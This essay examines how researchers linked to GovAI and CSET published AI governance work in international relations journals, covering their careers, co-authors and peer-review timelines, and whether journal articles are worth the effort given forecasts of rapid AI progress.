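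Dafoe made his worry about AI public in 2016, in an article with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". He also kept writing about conflict, his earlier subject. From 2019 to 2021, he published six articles on conflict in journals of political science and international relations, and only two on technology. Journals are slow to publish, so he had probably started some of the six before GovAI existed.

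GovAI treats this older work as part of its own record. Its page *Allan Dafoe* lists his articles on coercion and reputation under the same heading as those on strategic assets and electricity. GovAI also names *International Organization*, a leading journal of international relations, among the places where its researchers have published. The only article from that journal on Dafoe's page is "The Suffragist Peace", which he wrote with Trager and two others and which is about women's votes and war, not AI.

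Trager came to AI later. He worked in investment banking before his doctorate at Columbia, completed in 2007. An older UCLA biography describes his research on diplomacy, coercion and terrorism and does not mention AI. Scholars who discussed his 2017 book, *Diplomacy*, in a roundtable for ISSF, an online forum on international security, had criticisms but agreed that it was important. He had also been an associate editor of *International Studies Quarterly*, according to his biography at *Just Security*, an online law and policy forum.

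Dafoe and Trager wrote together in 2019 on whether a change of ruling party affects conflict, and in 2020 on women's votes. In 2021 they published a paper with Bressler on the costs of anarchy.

Other co-authors of Dafoe's articles on conflict also turned to AI. Joslyn Barnhart, who co-wrote "The Suffragist Peace", is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Baobao Zhang and Sophia Hatz wrote with Dafoe about how threats can provoke the country they are meant to frighten. Zhang now studies opinion about AI at Syracuse University and is a GovAI affiliate. Hatz, at Uppsala, co-wrote the Oxford initiative's 2025 blueprint for multinational AI development with many others. In 2026 she published a chapter on comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons (Uppsala University's *International AI Governance*).

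### Garfinkel, Ding and Emery-Xu

Garfinkel is the closest to an outsider among the younger authors. He studied physics, mathematics and philosophy at Yale, according to CNAS's *Ben Garfinkel*, and was considering a career in the philosophy of physics. He had become interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good. Dafoe was looking for researchers, and Garfinkel became a research assistant while working at the Centre for Effective Altruism.

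He told Anderljung, in mid-2019 or later, that he had just started his doctorate in international relations. The working paper on offense-defense scaling dates from May 2019, so he probably had little formal training in the field when he wrote it with a co-author who had plenty.

Shortly before *The Logic of Strategic Assets* was published, Ding was a doctoral candidate in international relations at Oxford, a GovAI researcher, and a fellow at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. He is now an assistant professor at George Washington University. Of the seven peer-reviewed articles he lists from 2021 to 2026, he wrote the first two with Dafoe, the next four alone, and the last with Dennis Li.

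Two of the solo articles, "The Diffusion Deficit" (2023) and "The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership" (2024), make much the same case for spreading technology widely as his 2024 book. His other recent articles are about safety:

- "Keep Your Enemies Safer" (2024) asks why the United States shared nuclear safety technology with some countries and not others. It gave the Soviet Union basic devices in the early 1960s, but withheld complex ones from China and Pakistan in the 1990s. Ding argued that complex devices require scientists to pass on practical know-how without revealing secrets, which takes trust built through close cooperation. Russia and the United States managed this after the Cold War.
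- "Machine Failing" (2024) traces military accidents, including the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, to decisions about software that contractors had made years or decades earlier with little input from its users.
- "Reputation Collectives" (2026), with Li, asks why China has a good safety record in nuclear power and civil aviation. In these industries, one company's accident damages every company's reputation, so international associations help the weakest members improve.

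Ding's questions are close to those that people worried about an AI race ask: whether rivals can share safety methods, how software causes disasters, and whether a country that is catching up will be careless. He could study them with archives, interviews and past accidents, and he discussed AI mostly when drawing out the implications.

Emery-Xu entered political science and the AI safety community at about the same time. According to Emery-Xu's CV, Emery-Xu began a doctorate in political science at UCLA in 2019 and took examinations in international relations before switching to economics. In 2020, Emery-Xu held a summer fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute and worked as Trager's research assistant. Open Philanthropy then provided $150,000 in early-career funding over three years. After the article on technology races, Emery-Xu wrote one more article on AI governance with Trager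 and Richard Jordan, and has since worked mainly on economics.

### The articles and their authors

The table lists peer-reviewed articles on technology and international politics published from 2019 to 2026 in security or international relations journals. At least one author of each article had worked for GovAI or CSET by the time of publication, or was working with GovAI. The entries come from the authors' publication lists and the organizations' pages. The table includes "Anarchy as Architect" (*International Studies Quarterly*, 2024), by Morgan MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe, which has not been discussed above. "Anarchy as Architect" examines how competition and technology shape the internal structure of states.

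The table leaves out Dafoe's articles on reputation and voting, and Emery-Xu's second article with Trager, because *AI & Society* is not a journal of international relations. It probably misses some work by people who spent only a short time at these organizations. "Earlier record" means an author had already published research in the field.

| Year | Article | Journal | Authors | Main affiliations | Earlier record |
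|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale? | Journal of Strategic Studies | Garfinkel, Dafoe | GovAI, Oxford | Dafoe |
| 2020 | Preparing the Cyber Battlefield | Texas National Security Review | Buchanan, Cunningham | CSET; George Washington University | Both |
| 2021 | The Logic of Strategic Assets | Security Studies | Ding, Dafoe | GovAI, Oxford | Dafoe |
| 2023 | Engines of Power | European Journal of International Security | Ding, Dafoe | George Washington University; DeepMind, GovAI | Both |
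| 2023 | The Diffusion Deficit | Review of International Political Economy | Ding | George Washington University | Ding |
| 2023 | Uncertainty, Information, and Risk | Journal of Conflict Resolution | Emery-Xu, Park, Trager | UCLA; Uber; Oxford, GovAI | Trager |
| 2024 | Bending the Automation Bias Curve | International Studies Quarterly | Horowitz, Kahn | University of Pennsylvania; CSET | Horowitz |
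| 2024 | The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership | International Studies Quarterly | Ding | George Washington University | Ding |
| 2024 | Keep Your Enemies Safer | European Journal of International Relations | Ding | George Washington University | Ding |
| 2024 | Machine Failing | Texas National Security Review | Ding | George Washington University | Ding |
| 2024 | Anarchy as Architect | International Studies Quarterly | MacInnes, Garfinkel, Dafoe | GovAI; Google DeepMind | Garfinkel, Dafoe |
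| 2025 | Full-Spectrum Propaganda | Security Studies | DiResta, Goldstein | Georgetown; CSET | Unclear |
| 2026 | Reputation Collectives | Review of International Political Economy | Ding, Li | George Washington University | Ding |

Ding wrote or co-wrote seven of the thirteen articles. Garfinkel, Ding and Emery-Xu each co-wrote their first article among them with Dafoe or Trager.

Only two of the articles are from 2025 or 2026, and neither has an author on the staff of GovAI or the Oxford initiative, though Ding is on GovAI's board. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists 35 publications between January 2025 and November 2026, on subjects such as the inner workings of AI models, ways to verify international agreements, and Europe's preparations for artificial general intelligence (AGI). One is about where rival countries could cooperate on technical AI safety, a question close to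 Ding's about nuclear weapons. The list doesn't give venues, but the only title on it known to have appeared in one of the six security journals is the 2023 article on technology races.

Part of the reason may be that the senior authors moved on to other work. Dafoe's recent publications are mostly about testing AI models for dangerous abilities and about safety policy at Google DeepMind. Trager leads an institute with its own reports to produce. A shortage of contacts is a less likely explanation, because GovAI's affiliates include the director of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs and Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the Navy.

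Established scholars have also taken up AI themselves. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Perry World House, a center at the University of Pennsylvania, collected papers it had commissioned with the research organization RAND. In one, Sarah Kreps argued that faster development of AGI could make relations between the great powers more stable. Erskine and Miller's *Computer says, "war"* (January 2026) introduced a special issue on AI and decisions to go to war. Scholars like these don't need the AI safety community to introduce them to the topic, and they may not share its conclusions.

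### Reading the acknowledgments

Authors usually thank people who commented on a draft, so acknowledgments roughly show who was reading whose work. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe thanked twenty people by name, as well as the anonymous reviewers and seminar audiences.

Several of the people Ding and Dafoe thanked were prominent in the AI safety community. Amanda Askell is a philosopher who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, Miles Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI, and Luke Muehlhauser announced Open Philanthropy's grant to CSET. Ding and Dafoe also thanked Ben Buchanan of CSET and GovAI colleagues, including Garfinkel.

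Six others were established scholars of international relations or political economy, and five of them taught at universities where Dafoe had studied or worked. Steven Weber and John Zysman were at Berkeley, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro at Yale, and Duncan Snidal at Oxford. These readers came through Dafoe's academic career, which began well before GovAI. Ding and Dafoe especially thanked Snidal and Weber.

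Some of these ties extended to co-authorship. Monteiro wrote an article with Dafoe on why threats work only if the target believes that giving in will bring safety. Snidal, Trager, Dafoe and others wrote a 2023 paper on international institutions for advanced AI. Some researchers also presented their work to both political scientists and AI governance researchers. Ding and Dafoe presented theirs at Oxford's international relations colloquium and at GovAI. Emery-Xu presented the technology race paper to GovAI and to the American Political Science Association in 2021.

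An acknowledgment doesn't show what a reader contributed. Weber may have reshaped the theory or only offered brief encouragement, and Askell may have disagreed with the whole theory.

### Who belongs to the AI safety community?

A person can belong to the community by sharing its central concern, working for its organizations or receiving its funding, and some members do only one or two of these.

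Garfinkel meets the first two criteria, though he was skeptical of the community's priorities. He told Anderljung that perhaps one in five of the effective altruists focused on the long term should be thinking about AI, and guessed that more than half were. Dafoe also qualifies, though he was a political scientist before he became part of the AI safety community.

Ding clearly belongs to the network, but he may not share all its beliefs. He has worked at GovAI and CSET, sits on GovAI's board, and wrote a 2018 *Foreign Affairs* article with Toner and Remco Zwetsloot criticizing the idea of an AI arms race. His website says his main interest is cooperation and competition in emerging technologies, and it doesn't mention existential risk. Since 2021 his career has looked like that of any successful young scholar of international relations, including a prize for his book.

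When Trager published *Diplomacy* in 2017, he studied how states judge one another's intentions and had no visible connection to AI safety. He now holds posts at GovAI and at an initiative that Open Philanthropy has funded. He is the clearest example of an established security studies scholar who moved into AI governance.

Horowitz already studied military technology, so he never needed to change subjects. In 2021, before the experiment on automation bias, he and Kahn wrote two papers with Dafoe, Zhang and others at GovAI that surveyed AI researchers about their views on ethics and governance and about where they wanted to live. These joint surveys are a professional tie and do not commit Horowitz to the community's worries about advanced AI. Counting him as a member would make the label too broad to be useful, since it would then cover any security scholar with a co-author at GovAI.

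The label "from the AI safety community" therefore suits Garfinkel and Emery-Xu best. For Ding and Trager, "connected to" is safer.

### What a senior co-author can supply

A newcomer can read the standard works on the offense-defense balance in a few weeks. It takes longer to learn which disputes are still active, which claims referees will object to, and whether an idea that seems new was published decades ago. Someone who has spent a decade in the field already knows much of this.

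Trager had long studied what states believe about one another. The article on technology races examines how the danger changes with what rivals know, so he was applying a familiar type of question to a new subject. Dafoe's experience was more statistical, which is less obviously relevant to the simple models and historical cases in his articles with Garfinkel and Ding. He may have contributed to the theory in those articles.

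A senior author may also judge better where to send a paper. An associate editor, for example, sees many submissions fail and learns why. Trager had already published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* with Dafoe and Andrew Bertoli in 2019, before the technology race article appeared there. But Dafoe's three central articles appeared in *Security Studies*, the *Journal of Strategic Studies* and the *European Journal of International Security*, and his publication list shows no earlier work in those journals.

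Senior authors may also help with framing. Emery-Xu's CV shows that the technology race paper already had its final title at a 2022 conference on the politics of emerging technology. By 2023 the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* had invited a revision. The authors may therefore have changed the title for political scientists before any referee at that journal asked them to, and Trager, who knew that audience best, could have suggested the change.

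A famous co-author's name should help less than their knowledge of the field, because referees don't see who wrote a manuscript. They may guess or find the working paper online, and editors usually know who wrote a manuscript when they decide whether to send it out for review. But a referee who doesn't recognize the author can judge only the argument, and an author who knows the field will usually make a better one.

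### Does a senior co-author make publication more likely?

The table can't show this either way, because it lists only published papers. If GovAI researchers had submitted twenty papers without a senior co-author and journals had rejected them all, the table would look the same as if they had submitted none.

Senior scholars also choose whom they work with, so Dafoe may have picked Garfinkel and Ding because they were already likely to write publishable papers. Ding's four solo articles are consistent with this, but he could also have learned to write such papers from Dafoe or during his doctorate at Oxford.

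There is some evidence that senior authors are not enough to get a paper into a journal. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the model of races in which states can wait, has both Trager and Dafoe as authors, yet *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026) still cites it as a GovAI draft from November 2022. The authors may never have submitted it. Testing whether established co-authors help would require the submission records of GovAI's researchers, including rejections, and enough papers to compare similar ones with and without such a co-author. There are so few articles that even complete records might not settle the question.

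## What a peer-reviewed article is worth to an AI governance researcher

Even with an experienced co-author, a journal article takes a lot of time that a researcher could spend writing reports or advising officials. Whether it is worth that time depends mostly on whom the researcher wants to convince and where they hope to work. Peer-reviewed articles are close to essential for a university career in international relations, but other employers seem to care about them much less.

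### The debate on the Effective Altruism Forum

A doctoral student asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, which journals were good places to publish research on AI governance. The student worried that the forum worked so well that researchers were posting there instead of submitting to journals. The student argued that journal articles would attract new researchers, bring feedback that tested the field's ideas, and make research by effective altruists more legitimate.

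One person advised aiming for the most prestigious journals in one's own discipline, "though it might not be worth the effort". The suggestions for political scientists included *International Organization*, *International Security*, the *American Journal of Political Science* and *PNAS*, a general science journal. Less prestigious journals such as *Global Policy* and *AI & Society* were more likely to be interested in work on AI governance. Another participant suggested the *Journal of Strategic Studies* and special issues on technology, and had placed an article in a law journal through one. Garfinkel and Dafoe also published their article on offense-defense scaling in a special issue.

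None of the thirteen known articles on technology by researchers connected to GovAI or CSET appeared in any of the four prestigious journals. Either the researchers did not submit them there or the editors rejected them.

Participants also discussed a trade-off between posting work online quickly and building "a respectable, legit academic field". One generally preferred speed but made an exception for doctoral research, which is already in academic form and so takes little extra work to submit.

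The people who wrote the early journal articles on AI governance do not seem to have entered the field by reading journals, because there was so little to read. Garfinkel came through effective altruism and a job as a research assistant, and Emery-Xu held a summer fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute. Articles may have attracted later newcomers, and someone could find out by asking them. A published literature probably also helps a student persuade a supervisor that AI governance is a suitable dissertation topic.

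Attracting authors is easier than keeping them. More than three thousand authors publish in mainstream political science journals for the first time each year, and most never do so again. Emery-Xu, for example, now works mainly on economics.

### Criticism from outsiders

People who write only for a forum may never learn that somebody had their idea decades ago. The basic idea behind OD-scaling, for example, goes back to 1960, and Garfinkel and Dafoe had to explain what they were adding to it. A commenter who publishes both on forums and in journals warned that referees would quickly demolish much of the work that feels like progress, because it is poorly thought through or repeats research the writers don't know. The commenter also worried that people who never write for peer review don't develop the skills to do so later.

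But an editor can also reject a paper without sending it to referees, and then the author learns very little. An economics professor described seven journals doing this to a paper on the risk of human extinction from transformative AI, which the professor had written with a colleague. One of the journals was *Futures*, which the doctoral student on the forum had heard was good. Its editors found the results potentially interesting but outside the journal's scope.

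When another journal finally sent the paper out for review, the referees recommended against publishing it. They objected that its probabilities were subjective and lacked evidence, that its definitions were too abstract to act on, and that it was too absolute in assuming nobody could reverse an AI takeover. The economist replied that the argument did not depend on any particular probability, because in most of the modeled cases even a very small chance of extinction would justify spending more on prevention. If that is right, the objection about probabilities missed the point. The objection about irreversibility seems fairer, since members of the AI safety community often take that assumption for granted and an outsider has good reason to question it.

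This is only the author's account, and it comes from economics. Another researcher replied that about ten of their own papers on transformative AI had passed peer review, after many rejections. So papers on this subject can pass peer review, but the topic may slow publication.

Researchers can also get outside criticism without a journal, as GovAI did when it had experts and forecasters check the estimates in its report on bioterrorism. But with this method, authors or their institute choose the reviewers. They are probably least likely to invite a skeptic who thinks the whole question is misguided, even though that skeptic may be the most useful reader.

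### Legitimacy with whom?

Officials rarely have time to read academic journals, and would find little direct advice in them. Of nearly 7,800 peer-reviewed articles on international relations in one dataset, fewer than 9 percent contained an explicit policy recommendation, compared with about 41 percent of articles in the magazines *Foreign Affairs* and *Foreign Policy*. An article might still help indirectly, if an official is more willing to trust an adviser with a scholarly reputation.

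Journals carry less weight among AI developers than in political science. Even the older researchers in machine learning have largely abandoned established journals for preprint servers, where they can post papers without waiting for review, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. A political scientist is more likely to impress AI developers with a good technical argument than with an article in a journal they have never read.

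A peer-reviewed article therefore adds legitimacy mostly among academics. That can matter for policy in the long run, because professors teach future officials and advise governments. But some people on the forum think the field already has too many academics. One writer estimated that fewer than 60 people in the United States worked full-time on AI governance advocacy, and wanted many researchers to join them. The writer argued that little of academic work's original effect survives, because the work helps specialists criticize a policy, their criticism helps others draft a better one, and advocates then have to persuade Congress to adopt it.

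That objection applies to academic research in general more than to journals, and advocates do need good proposals. In a guide written around 2023, the careers organization 80,000 Hours found few concrete proposals ready for governments to adopt. But *Security Studies* can do little about this shortage because its editors reject articles that are mainly about policy.

### What universities require

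The academic job market in political science is difficult. The American Political Science Association's *Students on the Job Market* (2026) reports that 77 percent of the doctoral students who looked for work in 2024–25 found a position, the lowest share in ten years. Only about 38 percent of those positions were on the tenure track, which leads to a permanent professorship, so roughly three in ten candidates got the kind of job most of them had presumably trained for. The survey covered only 181 students from 31 institutions. About a quarter of those who found positions specialized in international relations.

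The Midwest Political Science Association (MPSA 2025) counted 1,188 full-time academic posts advertised that year, 9.4 percent more than the year before. But a smaller share were tenure-track, and assistant professorships, the usual entry-level post, fell from 71.4 to 62.5 percent of the tenure-track posts.

Musgrave (2018), who had been both an applicant and a member of a hiring committee, called publishing a job candidate's most important qualification in *PhD Students Should Think About Publishing From Day One*. Publications don't guarantee a job, but candidates without any find it much harder to get one, and some committee members reportedly won't look at their CVs. An invitation to revise and resubmit can substitute for a publication if the journal is good enough. This matters for graduate students, who may apply for jobs long before a journal makes its final decision.

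The university where a candidate studied may matter just as much. In *Where You Earn Your PhD Matters*, Jepson and Hatemi collected data on tenure-track faculty in all 122 American political science departments that grant doctorates. The top fifth of departments had trained 75 percent of these faculty, and the bottom half had trained less than 5 percent. In the previous ten years, 49 departments had placed no graduates in such posts. Students at the top departments may also publish more, so these figures don't separate the effect of a famous university from that of good articles.

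Tenure requires a longer record, and departments usually avoid fixed rules. Boston University's *Department of Political Science Expectations for Tenure and Promotion* (2022) accepts books as well as articles in leading journals or in the journals of a candidate's subfield. In Creighton University's *Scholarship Expectations for Tenure and Promotion*, at least four peer-reviewed articles are one sign that a candidate has done enough. The University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa (2016) cites a 2009 survey in which about a third of American departments with graduate programs required a book manuscript for tenure, while most others accepted the equivalent in articles. One article in *Security Studies* would be a good start toward any of these standards but not enough to meet them.

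Policy reports count for less than journal articles in tenure decisions. In 2014, 1,620 American scholars of international relations estimated how much their institutions valued various publications for tenure, with an article in a top journal set at 100. They put a policy report slightly above 50 but thought it should be worth about 75. They thought a post on a leading blog should be worth 26, more than they believed it counted for then. These scores show relative standing and can't be added up to equal an article, since no department would grant tenure for a long list of blog posts. The estimates also reflect scholars' beliefs about their colleagues rather than actual tenure votes. Still, a researcher who spends five years writing reports at GovAI or CSET should expect most political science departments to value those reports less than journal articles.

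Schools of international affairs are more sympathetic to policy work than ordinary political science departments. The one at George Washington University, where Ding teaches, advertised a tenured post in security studies that could begin in fall 2025. Applicants needed a record of engagement with policymakers as well as scholars, but they also needed a doctorate, a strong publication record and external funding. The post was for an associate or full professor, so it is a better guide to what a mid-career scholar needs than to what gets a new graduate hired.

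In a survey of American international relations scholars in late 2019, 63 percent said their university should value policy engagement in tenure and promotion, but only 31 percent said it did. The response rate was about 18 percent, and people interested in policy were more likely to answer. More than a third of respondents also worried that scholars distort their views to please policy audiences, though fewer than 5 percent admitted to holding back their own.

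### Think tanks, companies and governments

80,000 Hours advised newcomers to AI governance to build skills, knowledge, contacts and credentials useful in many jobs. It was wary of people starting a generic academic career in the vague hope of doing important research later, because universities often reward other work. But it thought a researcher who already had tenure could use the position as a credible platform. The field has grown a good deal since 2023, so some of the advice may be out of date.

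80,000 Hours thought that almost any significant job involving AI, or an impressive AI credential, might get a person quite far in a US government career. An official also has to know how policy works and become someone colleagues invite to meetings. A journal article could serve as a credential, but so could a technical degree or a year on a lawmaker's staff.

AI companies need people who can model threats, develop rules for the companies' own conduct and work with governments. A published article shows that someone can sustain a long argument, a useful skill for this work, but so does a good report. The companies also have models and information that outsiders can't get, so some researchers may prefer to work there even if they publish less.

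Think tanks hire people to write, but not mainly for journals. Many of CSET's founders came from intelligence agencies and government departments. GovAI leaves journal names out of its annual list of publications, which suggests that a journal's prestige matters less there than on an academic CV. 80,000 Hours suggested that people test whether they are suited to this research by writing responses to existing work and asking for comments. It advised against spending much more than a month on this without funding or real encouragement, and a security journal can take far longer than that to review one manuscript.

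Employers need to see a candidate's work somewhere. An independent researcher who took part in two AI governance training programs complained that neither had published the participants' projects and asked how anyone could hire the people who wrote them. The programs could solve most of this problem by publishing the projects on their websites, without involving a journal.

### Where the authors went

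The central articles were followed by quite different careers. Ding became a professor, Dafoe went to Google DeepMind, Garfinkel directs GovAI, and Trager co-leads the Oxford initiative. Kahn joined CSET and also worked on AI policy at the Defense Department.

Ding's career best fits the view that articles lead to academic jobs. "Engines of Power", his article with Dafoe on electricity and military power, listed his affiliation as George Washington University when it came out in February 2023. Of the seven peer-reviewed articles he lists, only "The Logic of Strategic Assets" is from before that year. He therefore seems to have got the post with one article in a leading security journal and another probably under review or newly accepted, much as Musgrave's advice would suggest. But he also had a doctorate from Oxford, a fellowship at Stanford and experience at two policy institutes, and the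 hiring committee may have cared more about his plans for a book.

The order of events makes it harder to credit the articles for the other researchers' jobs. Dafoe founded GovAI in 2018, before any of the five articles appeared, and had been publishing on war for years when he moved to DeepMind. Kahn had apparently joined CSET before her article with Horowitz came out in a journal, so only the draft could have helped her get the job.

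There are other reasons not to treat these careers as evidence of how articles affect careers. A talented and well-connected researcher is likely to get both a good job and a good publication, even if neither helps with the other. A job can also lead to articles, by giving someone time to write and colleagues to write with. And a list of successful authors leaves out people who published an article but failed to find a post, as well as people who succeeded without publishing an article. Toner, for example, became CSET's interim executive director, and she wrote none of the thirteen known articles.

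A better test would compare researchers whose papers a journal narrowly accepted with researchers whose papers it narrowly rejected. The two groups should be similar in ability, so a difference in their later jobs would be some evidence of the article's effect. Only the journals have the records needed, and they would have few AI governance papers to compare.

### Twenty months for one article

The dates printed with "Engines of Power" make it possible to follow one paper closely:

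| Event | Date | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and Dafoe post the working paper | June 2021 | |
| The journal receives the manuscript | February 11, 2022 | About 8 months |
| The journal receives the revised version | November 30, 2022 | About 9½ months |
| The journal accepts it | December 2, 2022 | 2 days |
| The article goes online | February 2023 | About 2 months |

The eight months before submission may have included work on the paper, other projects, or a rejection elsewhere. The next nine and a half months cover both the referees' reading and the authors' revisions, and the dates do not show how long each took. The paper was accepted two days after the revised version arrived, which suggests that little was still in dispute.

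The working paper was public for the whole twenty months, so nobody had to wait for the argument. Ding and Dafoe were waiting for the journal's approval and the changes that came with it, and they could do other things in the meantime. The main burden was the hours they spent revising, which can't be worked out from the published dates.

Twenty months is a long time if AI is about to cause major changes. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately and substantially slowed development. They used the term to mean, roughly, AI good enough that an AI company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive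 before 2028.

A working paper posted in December 2026 would be published as an article in August 2028 if it followed the same schedule as "Engines of Power". Even if the authors submitted it the day they posted it, the article would not appear until about December 2027. An assistant professor hired in 2027 would usually face a tenure decision in the early 2030s. If Lifland and colleagues are right, an article meant to influence the arrival of such systems could come out too late, and the career it was meant to help might no longer exist in its present form.

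But the forecast had changed quickly and could change again. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish forecaster had given only a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The forecast changed mainly because METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues said they had published in a hurry and might have made errors, but they thought any errors were very unlikely to overturn their main conclusions.

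A researcher can take the forecast seriously enough to change plans without being certain of it. It makes sense to put urgent advice to governments in a form they can read this month, and to save journals for questions that will still matter in several years. Someone early in an academic career may want to keep publishing in journals in case the forecast is wrong, since a gap of several years on a CV would then hurt their career.

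### Ways to publish faster

Posting a working paper before publishing in a journal, as Ding and Dafoe did, gets the argument to readers at once. This is easy for someone at a well-known institute but can be harder for others. The independent researcher who had taken part in the two training programs wanted to post on the preprint server arXiv, but had no university affiliation and so needed an endorsement from an established author. The researcher wrote to three and got no reply.

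A short policy article alongside the long one reaches a different audience. Garfinkel and Dafoe published one in *War on the Rocks* four months after their journal article. The outlet was a good choice because policymakers consult it fairly often, and much more often than they consult several blogs run by academics. Such articles can also lead other scholars to the longer work, but would do little for an academic career on their own. The scholars surveyed in 2014 thought their institutions valued an op-ed or magazine article only slightly more than a quarter as much as an article in a top journal.

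Some people have suggested a new journal. One forum writer complained that a 9,000-word post counts for nothing on an academic CV, while the same text would count for a lot in a peer-reviewed journal run by effective altruists. The economist whose paper was rejected wanted a mainstream journal that the major citation indexes would list, and thought that one devoted only to existential risk from AI would look too niche. A new journal could spare authors from editors who dislike the topic. But if most of its referees came from the AI safety community, authors would get less of the outside criticism that is one of the main reasons to publish in journals.

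The Unjournal arranges expert assessments of research that is already public, and authors remain free to submit the same work to a journal. Someone who helped set it up wrote on the forum that they hoped its top rating would eventually carry more credibility in some circles than an article in *Futures*. The rating would help a job candidate only if the hiring committee knew what it meant and trusted the people who gave it.

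Even open evaluation takes time. According to The Unjournal's *Team Discussion* (2026), the organizers were considering in April whether to evaluate Ord's work on how AI improves as developers scale up reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward. They had not decided whether to check one chain of calculations or review the wider evidence, nor whether to publish formal ratings or a quick forum post. They also asked whether they were already too late.
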